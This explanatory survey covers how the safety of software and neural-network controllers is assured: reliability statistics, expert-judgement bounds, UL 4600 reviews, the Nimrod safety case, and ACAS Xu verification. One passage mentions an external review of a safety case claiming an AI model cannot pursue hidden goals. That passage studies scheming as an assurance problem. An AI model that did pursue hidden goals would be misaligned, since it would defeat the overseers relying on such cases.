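**Testing for long enough is impossible.** At a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a single computer would run for an average of a billion hours, or 114,000 years, before its first failure. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, of testing without a failure. Butler and Finelli's example, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, is ten times stricter. At that rate, even 10,000 computers tested at once would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

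Littlewood and Strigini reach the same result with a Bayesian calculation, which begins with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For a tester with no useful prior belief, the chance that software will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of another billion.

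**A record of past repairs cannot replace the missing hours of testing.** Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear. Developers find the common faults early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing one improves reliability little. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

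A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester starts counting again from zero, as after retraining a learned controller.

A good development process is not enough either. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the method will fail next time is still one in twelve. This estimate is generous, because most earlier products have not run long enough for anyone to know whether they achieved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

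**Redundancy cannot close the gap either.** Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would seldom fail in the same hour if their failures were independent. But experiments show that separately written programs tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Two networks trained on the same recordings would probably tend to fail together too.

The premise about testing time is the easiest to dispute. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Most controllers handle many inputs per second, but simulation has become much cheaper. If a simulator ran 8,192 copies at once, as in the training of the Crazyflie drone, and each ran 100 times faster than real time, it would simulate 3 billion hours in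 about five months.

In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that computers have made very long tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results are correct. Suppose a simulator leaves out a kind of icing that occurs once in a million flight hours, and the controller fails in half of those cases. The true failure rate is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the limit, however many failure-free hours the simulator produces.

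Expert judgement is supposed to fill this gap. It enters the Bayesian calculation as the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to believe in a median time to failure of a million hours, essentially has to believe in it before testing begins.

DO-178B, the aviation standard of the time, listed good practices instead of setting a numerical requirement for software errors, because no method of measuring such errors was considered trustworthy. A regulator who accepts these practices as sufficient for a flight-critical function is still making a judgement about a very rare event.

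### The conservative bound

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examine how large a claim an expert's opinion can support on its own. They assume that some uncertainty about a safety claim is nearly always unavoidable, so their approach requires experts to state both a claim and their confidence in it.

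Suppose an expert is 1 − x confident that the failure probability is at most y. The remaining doubt, x, covers everything the expert might have got wrong. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system fails on every demand if the expert is wrong. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

To claim 10⁻³ on the strength of a belief in 10⁻⁴, the expert needs

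x = (0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009,

which means being about 99.91% sure. An expert who is only 99% sure of 10⁻⁴ can safely claim just 0.0101, about one failure in 100 demands. A more ambitious belief hardly helps. Even if the expert were 99% sure that the software was perfect, the safe claim would still be 0.01.

This is a problem for the usual practice of calling an estimate conservative if one is 95% or 99% confident in it. But the worst case is also very pessimistic, because a system that failed on every demand is very unlikely to have reached the reviewers.

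### Adding failure-free operation

A few successful demands are enough to rule out that worst case. Take the expert who is 99% sure of 10⁻⁴, and let the system then handle n independent, representative demands without a failure. Now the most damaging possibility is a system that fails about once in n demands, which is bad enough to matter but still has a fair chance of passing the test. By Bayes' rule, the expert's doubt adds only about

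x / (e · n)

to the failure probability, where e is 2.718. After 100 clean demands, the claim improves from 0.0101 to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and after 1,000 it is very close to 10⁻⁴. Even an expert who was only 80% sure at the start could claim about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 clean demands. Without an expert, the same test would support only 3 × 10⁻³ at 95% confidence.

Review and testing together can therefore achieve what neither could alone, at least for the reliability that nuclear regulators expect of a single system. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, combining them helps much less. If an expert is 99% sure of that rate and the software then runs for 10,000 hours without failure, the remaining doubt still adds about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the estimated failure rate, or 370 times the target. To reduce that addition to 10⁻⁹, the expert would have to be 99.997% sure. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 conclusion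 that combining kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

The calculation also assumes that the test adds information independent of the expert's judgment. But an expert who never thought of sensor delay may have approved a test plan that leaves it out, and clean results would then not help reveal the expert's most serious mistake. Littlewood describes a general difficulty with combining different kinds of evidence, which is that it is often hard to tell how much they depend on each other.

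*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies bounds that combine statistical evidence with claims of improvement. A carmaker would need this kind of argument to count the kilometres driven by an old driving network as evidence for the safety of its successor.

Designers can make the experts' task easier by adding a simple backup. Littlewood considers a complex primary system that fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and a secondary system simple enough that it may have no faults. If experts put the chance that the secondary has any fault at 10⁻², and the presence of a fault is independent of the primary's failures, the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. The primary could be a learned system, because its failure probability can come from testing. The 10⁻² could come from a mathematical proof, with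 some allowance for errors in the proof.

### How well calibrated are the experts?

An expert is well calibrated if claims made with 99% confidence turn out to be true 99% of the time. The evidence that experts meet this standard is poor. Littlewood cites Henrion and Fischhoff's study of uncertainty in physical constants, which found that physicists were overconfident both individually and as a community. The physicists had an advantage over software reviewers, because later measurements could show them how wrong they had been.

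For software, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Littlewood mentions civil aircraft whose good safety records have vindicated the claims made for them, but also the first Ariane 5 rocket, on which equally competent engineers were wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a thorough assessment can fail. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, goes further, calling the expensive analyses behind such claims "so often wrong". But disasters attract attention, so we can't use a list of them to estimate what share of all assessments was wrong.

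Better records of past errors would help. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a property that analysts had "proved" turned out to be false. But records are unlikely to confirm the confidence that the conservative bound requires. Showing that experts who say they are "99.91% sure" are right that often would take about 3,300 such judgements without an error, each about a system whose true failure probability later became known. Measuring each probability would take thousands of demands on the system.

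### Applying the demand to machine learning

ONR and the Environment Agency have explored AI through a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators work through a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. Participants in the *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* wrote a mock safety case and discussed two applications, one in structural integrity. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) called the pilot the first sandbox in nuclear regulation anywhere. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reported that the pilot's recommendations included comparing AI with traditional technology and introducing AI in phases.

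A second sandbox received £260,000. The Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation* gave two possible test cases, reading X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste. ONR published its summary report, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), in April, and announced in May that the project had shown industry could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing rules (ONR, 2026). A sandbox can show that the rules leave room for a proposal, but a mock case doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge whether a particular network is safe. ONR said the main areas of learning were the assurance of AI, the skills needed to assess it and its place in existing safety cases. It is preparing a handbook for future sandboxes.

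Other regulators are at a similar stage. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that an OECD project wrote a mock case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. The British, American and Canadian regulators have issued joint principles for AI. Principles have to be general, so the 2023 guide gives a more concrete idea of what an inspector might ask.

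Parts of that guide would be hard to apply to a learned protection system. Production excellence begins with a complete and unambiguous specification, but training data would take over part of the specification's role. Independent analysts would face the same obstacle as aviation's reviewers, who can trace a requirement no further than the network's weights. The guide also gives priority to deterministic methods, with statistics in support, but for a network the statistics may well be the stronger evidence. A tester can run 46,000 representative demands on a frozen network or on conventional code, and the result means the same thing in both cases.

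If the operator couldn't supply the rest of the case, ONR would by default let the operator count on the network for only about seven demands in ten. For the most important safety functions, ONR would also expect one of the other protection systems to work without a computer.

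## UL 4600: lists of prompts, independent assessors and experiments on checklist reviews

British nuclear inspectors expect the operator to argue that its protection system is safe, and an independent team to examine the system separately. UL 4600, an American safety standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars, divides the work similarly. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor judges whether it is convincing. The standard adds long lists of prompts to remind the developer of hazards and common mistakes.

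### How the standard works

UL, a testing and standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 as *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), with prompts mainly for cars and vans. The third and most recent edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), has 291 pages and adds driverless lorries. It does not cover Tesla's system in the Netherlands because a driver supervises that system.

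Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement followed by prompts, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The prompts are graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. A panel of 31 experts voted to approve the standard.

UL (2023) describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A developer could therefore respond to every prompt and still have an unsafe product, so someone has to judge the case as a whole. The developer also checks its own case, which UL called a "self-audit" until the second edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), renamed it a "self-assessment".

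### One prompt, from question to finding

Suppose a company has built a driverless minibus for a hospital site, with a neural network that converts camera images into steering and braking commands. In its safety case, the company claims that the minibus brakes in time for pedestrians throughout its operating domain, which includes rain and darkness. It argues that the network was trained on enough examples of pedestrians and passed its braking tests. Its evidence is 50,000 training clips and the test reports.

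One prompt might be "Has the developer considered gaps in the training data?" (The wording is invented, but the standard covers machine learning.) The engineers sort their clips by condition and find that only 14 show a person under an umbrella at night. They do 60 runs on a dark test track with a dummy holding an umbrella. The minibus brakes in time in all 60, and the engineers add the results to the safety case.

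The assessor then has to decide whether this is enough. By the zero-failure rule, 60 clean runs support a failure rate below about 5%, so the minibus could still miss about one such pedestrian in 20. The assessor also learns that the track was dry. People mostly carry umbrellas in the rain, when headlights reflect off the road and may interfere with the cameras. The assessor concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim for rainy nights. The company can run more tests on a wet track or stop the service when it rains after dark.

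The engineers counted their clips because of the prompt, but the assessor had to notice the dry track, and a different assessor might have missed it.

### Why prompts and not fixed tests

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600. In slides to which he contributed, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) argue that traditional safety engineering is necessary but not sufficient for autonomous machines, and that developers also need to collect measurements and evidence about their engineering processes and use both in a safety case. According to a remark quoted by Mobility Engineering, the prompts are meant to ensure that developers "don't miss something that matters".

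A fixed umbrella test would be easier to judge, but a company could train its network specifically to pass it, and the test would be pointless for a driverless lorry in a mine. A prompt about gaps in the data applies to both vehicles, and each developer has to work out what it means for its own product. The drawback is that two developers' answers to the same prompt can differ greatly in quality.

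Public evidence of how developers use the standard is limited. Nat Beuse, an early member of the panel and then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, told Mobility Engineering that nobody can "pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it", but that it forces a company to organise its safety argument. Uber's top-level claim was that its vehicles were safe enough for public roads. Beuse's comments are a developer's opinion of the standard's usefulness, and an assessor's verdict on a finished vehicle would be better evidence.

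A checklist may also grow too long. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024), a guide for software engineers, warns that teams tend to add items without ever removing any, until the list is unusable. It suggests splitting such a list into smaller ones. Experiments on how people read technical documents give some support to this advice.

### What the reading experiments found

In 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment on whether checklists help reviewers find faults in requirements for control software. Working in teams of three, 48 graduate students read two requirements documents. One, for a car's cruise control, had 26 known faults, and the other, for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, had 42. The researchers had not planted these faults. Each student worked alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to combine its findings.

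Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, describe the three methods and repeat the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Unguided readers received only a general classification of faults. Checklist readers also received questions from industrial checklists, such as what the system does when input arrives too fast for it to process. Scenario readers each followed a step-by-step procedure for one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

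Student teams found 51% of the known faults with scenarios and 35% with the other methods. The professionals found 38% and 21%. Checklists gave no advantage over unguided reading in either group. The professionals did significantly worse with checklists than with unguided reading, averaging about 16% against 26%, although each average comes from only four inspections.

Oddly, the professionals found fewer faults than the students. The students were taking a course in formal methods, so they may have had more practice at reading formal notation, which made up most of each document.

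Even the professionals who used scenarios missed 62% of the known faults. At meetings, the professional teams found 5.0% of the faults for the first time, but failed to report 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers forgot these faults or that colleagues persuaded them not to report them. An assessor can guard against this by writing down every doubt before discussing it with the developer.

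### Replications that disagree

*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) lists five experiments that compared these scenarios with checklists, all using the same two control systems.

| Experiment | Participants | Did scenarios find more faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48, university | Yes |
| Bari, 1997 | 30, university | No |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50, university | Only for the cruise control |
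| Linköping, 1998 | 24, university | No |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18, industry | Yes |

A later analysis of all five experiments, summarised by Regnell and colleagues, found that the effects varied too much to be treated as a single effect. The two clear successes were both in American experiments. The American readers may have known better how cruise control should behave, because it was more common in American cars, or they may have known the notation better, but neither explanation could be tested with the data.

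The result on checklists has held up better. The experiments at Maryland, Bari and Lucent all included unguided readers, and none found that readers with checklists did better. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined experiments on a related method in which each reviewer takes the point of view of, for example, a user, a designer or a tester. Teams using this method found more faults than unguided teams but fewer than teams with checklists. This is only indirect evidence that checklists may help, and Ciolkowski also found strong signs that researchers' expectations had influenced the results.

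One reason for the disagreement may be that many experiments changed two things at once. Scenario readers had a narrower task than checklist readers and received instructions on how to do it. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, separated the two by giving some of their 43 students short checklists as narrow as the scenarios. They found no evidence that the extra instructions helped, and the students were happier with the checklists.

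If the narrower task is what helps, an assessment team using UL 4600 should divide up the prompts, perhaps giving one person those on training data and another those on sensors. But both people could then miss a problem like the wet road, because it depends on both the data and the cameras. Different roles may also produce less variety than expected. Regnell and colleagues had 30 students read as users, designers or testers, and found no significant difference in which faults the three groups covered.

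Experience is no guarantee either. In a NASA experiment that they summarise, more experienced reviewers did not find more faults.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

In the experiments, researchers had a list of known faults with which to compare the results, but an assessor has no such list. Regnell and colleagues mention a partial substitute called capture-recapture, which biologists also use to count fish. Two reviewers work separately and then compare their findings. If they find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, the estimated total is

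N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose one assessor finds 12 faults in the minibus's safety case and another finds 10, including 6 of the first assessor's 12. The second assessor found half of the faults the first found, so those 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that an assessor's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other assessor found it. In practice, some faults are hard for everyone to find. If neither assessor thinks about wet roads, their findings will overlap just as much, and the estimate won't include faults involving wet roads. The method also fails if the assessors get different prompts, because their findings will then overlap little even if the review was thorough.

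### Do reviewers find the same flaws in a safety case?

Flaws in a safety case are often less clear-cut than faults in requirements, which can be as plain as two lines that contradict each other. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found that faulty reasoning was common and followed recurring patterns. They turned these patterns into a list of fallacies for developers and regulators, but two reviewers using the list could still disagree on whether a particular argument is fallacious.

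*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure such disagreement in practice. Outside reviewers examined an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to pursue hidden goals, and found an incomplete top-level claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved doubts. Two reviewers checked the logic of every element, each taking a separate branch before criticising the other's work. This is an efficient way to find flaws, but it doesn't show how many of the same flaws both would have found working independently.

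Reviewers may also lack the information they need. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), authors tend to assume that reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do, and reviewers sometimes have to search through files to find the argument. The minibus's assessor, for example, had to learn that the track was dry before being able to object to it.

### The Nimrod safety case

A badly made safety case can also leave people more confident in a dangerous machine. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the loss for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role.

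The Nimrod safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He thought the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork and box-ticking. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* also quotes his criticism that many military safety cases were too long, obscurely written and not focused on the major hazards, and that some were written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft.

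Critics see a more general problem, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. A safety case starts from the conclusion that the product is safe, and its author and readers may then look for support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to a presentation by Britain's military aviation regulator (UK MAA, 2014).

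Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the objection about bias seriously, but they reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project. They also point out that nobody has established how effective most other safety activities are. The Nimrod safety case failed badly, but we can't tell from it whether a checklist audit by the same people would have gone any better, because they could have ticked the boxes just as carelessly.

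### Independence and the search for doubts

One reply to the critics is to use an independent assessor, who has less reason to want a favourable answer. This should help, but the Nimrod's safety case had an independent participant too. An outsider who arrives late, knows little about the aircraft or depends on the developer for future work may be formally independent without being an effective check.

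Another reply is to require authors to look for reasons why their own claims might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. Published examples are rare. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and often found partial safety cases that didn't mention defeaters. It ended up with six safety arguments, taken from ten papers, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories.

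*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each doubt, with fields for the claim in question, the source of the doubt, the possible harm, the conditions in which the problem appears, any disagreements, the remaining risk and the reviewers' expertise. The minibus's card would record the doubt that reflections from a wet road might hide a pedestrian under an umbrella. If the expertise field listed two software engineers and nobody who knew about cameras, a later assessor could see why the question needed another look. But someone still has to think of the doubt before filling in a card.

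Training may make assessors less prone to confirmation bias. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues ran an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country and found that training reduced their bias (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*). The result is encouraging for software assessors, but these analysts forecast threats such as wars and pandemics, so it doesn't tell us how many more flaws trained assessors would find.

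### From requirements to training procedures

The reading experiments used documents written by people. People also write part of a learned controller's design, including the reward formula, the simulator settings and the description of the data. If they leave out sensor delay, a reviewer has to notice the omission, much as the readers in the experiments had to notice missing functions. The low detection rates are therefore a good reason not to treat a single expert's approval of a training procedure as proof that nothing is missing.

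The percentages from the experiments don't carry over to reviews of learned controllers. Two contradictory requirements are always a fault, but a training range that stops at 1.1 kilograms may or may not cause trouble at 1.2. A reviewer can only flag the range as suspicious, and a test is needed to find out. An assessor with access to the controller can ask for that test, though, and may have weeks to work, while the readers in the experiments had two hours and only the text.

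Researchers could run a more direct experiment by training a set of controllers, some with deliberate flaws such as a missing reward term or a gap in the data, and testing which ones fail. Reviewers would then examine the training records with a long list of prompts, a short one or none. The set should include controllers that look badly trained but work well, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

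## ACAS Xu: expert scrutiny and mathematical proof of a neural-network controller

Researchers have spent years studying the 45 small neural networks of ACAS Xu, which tell a drone how to avoid other aircraft, and have had access to all the weights. The assessor of a safety case may have only a few weeks and an incomplete file. The researchers have proved that some of the networks' advice is right for every input in a region, which testing cannot show. Others have since found encounters in which a drone that follows the advice collides with another aircraft.

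### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision-avoidance system. An early prototype stored its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which might have been too large for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the neural networks that engineers trained to replace the table. The networks take up less than three megabytes.

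Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

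The system picks one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values). Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a network could still give bad advice for inputs between those tested.

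### How Reluplex searches for a broken rule

Reluplex is a program that takes a network and a rule and searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the region searched.

The search is hard because each unit can be on or off. A unit calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), which is z when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If we knew which units were on, the network would be a linear formula, and a standard method called simplex could search it quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

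Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two hidden units, which is small enough to work by hand. For an input x,

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the rule is that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for an exception, starting with every value at zero and repairing whatever is wrong:

- The output y is too small, so it raises y to 0.5.
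- Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so it raises h₁ to 0.5.
- But h₁ should equal max(0, x), and x is still 0, so it raises x to 0.5.
- That makes −x equal to −0.5, so h₂ should be 0, which it already is.

Everything now fits, and x = 0.5 breaks the rule. Reluplex never had to guess which units were on.

An example of a rule that holds is that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Neither h₁ nor h₂ can exceed 1, but this only guarantees that y is at most 2, so Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, the second unit passes on 0, and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Since y stays below 1.5 in both cases, the rule is proved.

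Settling the first unit also settled the second. Similarly, in the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. Reluplex also delays each split until it has repaired the same unit five times. Reluplex can still take extremely long in the worst case because the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

### Which rules held

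Katz and colleagues tested ten rules, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

| Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
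| 4. The same, if it is flying away but more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. If it is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
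| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advice changes from "weak right" to "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Like rule 6, for another network and region | 1 | Proved |

The 41 proofs of the first rule took about 110 hours in total, and proving the sixth rule for a single network took 50 hours.

When a rule fails, Reluplex can't tell whether the network or the rule is wrong, so someone who knows what the advice should be has to decide. Katz and colleagues report the 35 failures of rule 2 as acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may be told to keep turning even if the intruder is far away. In the failure of rule 8, the network was at fault. It disagreed with the lookup table, as it also had in simulations, and the plan was to retrain it.

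A proof is also only as useful as the rule it proves. Rule 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and heading almost straight at the drone, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn would move the drone about 20 feet sideways, but it needs to miss the intruder by 500 feet. The network is right not to advise "clear of conflict", but its advice can make little difference at that point.

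The team also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs altered the advice. At the other two, no change of up to 0.025 altered it, but some change of up to 0.05 did. Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires comparing two copies of the network, and the team could do this only for small networks.

### Following the advice through an encounter

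All these rules concern a single pass through a network. Katz and colleagues suggested verifying that following the advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this for the closed loop of networks and aircraft in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

The setup makes the task easy for the networks. The sensors are perfect, the drone carries out each turn command immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. If a collision still happens, sensor noise or a slow response can't be the cause.

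Bak and Tran's program starts from the collisions and works backwards. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and vertical movement. For each group, the program works out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the networks there to check whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. It drops the positions where they wouldn't and goes back another second from the rest. If no positions are left, the aircraft can't reach that group. If the remaining positions go back to where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

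The program rounds the distances, speeds and angles before it runs a network, to keep the number of positions finite. The rounding itself could cause a collision, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and exact values.

They usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, a slow drone starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range but can't get clear in time. A longer range might fix this, and the original table may well have had the same problem. In another, more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the drone is already moving out of its path when the networks turn it back into the path.

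In a third collision, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before impact, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. An engineer reading the list of inputs could have suspected it, since angles that wrap around are a common problem in programming. A local robustness test would probably have missed it, because it would treat the two inputs as far apart.

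Random simulation finds such collisions much less reliably. When both aircraft started at the same height, 150 million simulated encounters produced about 1,700 collisions, or one in 88,000. When they started at different heights, another 150 million produced about seven. Even at the higher rate, a test of 46,000 random encounters, the number that would support the strictest nuclear claim, would have had a 59% chance of finding no collision. The simulations also missed some types of encounter. In the same-height collisions they found, the drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

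The number of collisions a system prevents overall doesn't show whether it also causes new ones. Developers of collision-avoidance systems might reply that they judge a system by that number, and most people would want a system installed if it prevented 990 collisions out of 1,000 and caused three new ones. But a certifier who knows about those three has to decide whether to accept them.

Bak and Tran proved safety in one case, for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers only the version with rounding. With the original networks, they found a collision for a drone flying at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,000 feet per second would cross the whole danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks.

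They suggest that certifiers could use the rounding. If the drone itself rounded its inputs, the controller would behave like a large finite table, and the method could check it however big the network was. This table would be similar to the one the networks replaced, but the networks would store it in much less memory.

### How researchers prove stability

A collision-avoidance system has to avoid certain situations, while a hover controller has to return the drone to a resting point. To prove that it does, engineers need a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from the first section that keeps falling until the system is at rest. Several recent methods train a second neural network to be this function and then check it.

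In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) build the function V from the same on-off units as Reluplex's networks. The units divide the possible states into regions, and V has a constant slope within each one. The program checks that V is positive at the corners of every region, except at the resting point, and that V falls everywhere inside the regions. If it finds a state where either condition fails, it adds the state to the training data and trains V again.

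The two-unit network above is a simple example because its output is the absolute value of its input, V(e) = |e|. Suppose a controller's error e changes at a rate of −e + e²/2.

- For positive e, V has a slope of 1 and changes at the rate −e + e²/2, which is negative only while e is below 2.
- For negative e, V has a slope of −1 and changes at the rate e − e²/2, which is always negative.

The proof therefore works for errors between −1.5 and 1.5. If the range were extended to 3, the check would fail, for example at e = 2.5, where the error grows. Retraining V would not help, because the controller itself is unstable beyond 2.

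With more than one variable, a system can leave the checked range while V is still falling. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore certifies only the states where V is below a value c, which is set low enough that all these states lie inside the checked range. A system that starts in one of these states can't leave the set, because V would have to rise.

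These proofs have worked for small systems. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver called dReal confirmed that a neural controller would hold an iron ball at a set height, for every state in a chosen range. Three numbers describe the ball's state, but a drone's motion usually takes twelve. Dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals gives a million boxes for the ball and 10²⁴ for the drone.

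Current methods are more sophisticated than a grid, but size is still their main difficulty. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one older approach often gives useless bounds over large ranges and that solvers scale badly. Yarbrough and colleagues say their program lists a network's regions over 150 times faster than competing tools and has proved stability for systems that other verifiers could not handle. They also proved that checking this kind of Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely.

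If the machine obeys linear equations, engineers can simplify the check by using only the fact that each unit's output lies between fixed multiples of its input. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) uses this fact to turn the question into a matrix inequality that standard software can solve. If there is a solution, the error dies out at a guaranteed rate from any starting point. The check can reject a good controller, because the inequality has to hold for every unit that stays within those limits, including ones that behave worse than the real units. The paper's training procedure accepts a controller only if it passes this check or a separate one for a limited region.

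All these proofs depend on the equations that describe the machine. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the equations are exact, there is a single resting point, and the controlled system responds smoothly. Taken literally, the last assumption rules out controllers made of on-off units, because their output has kinks.

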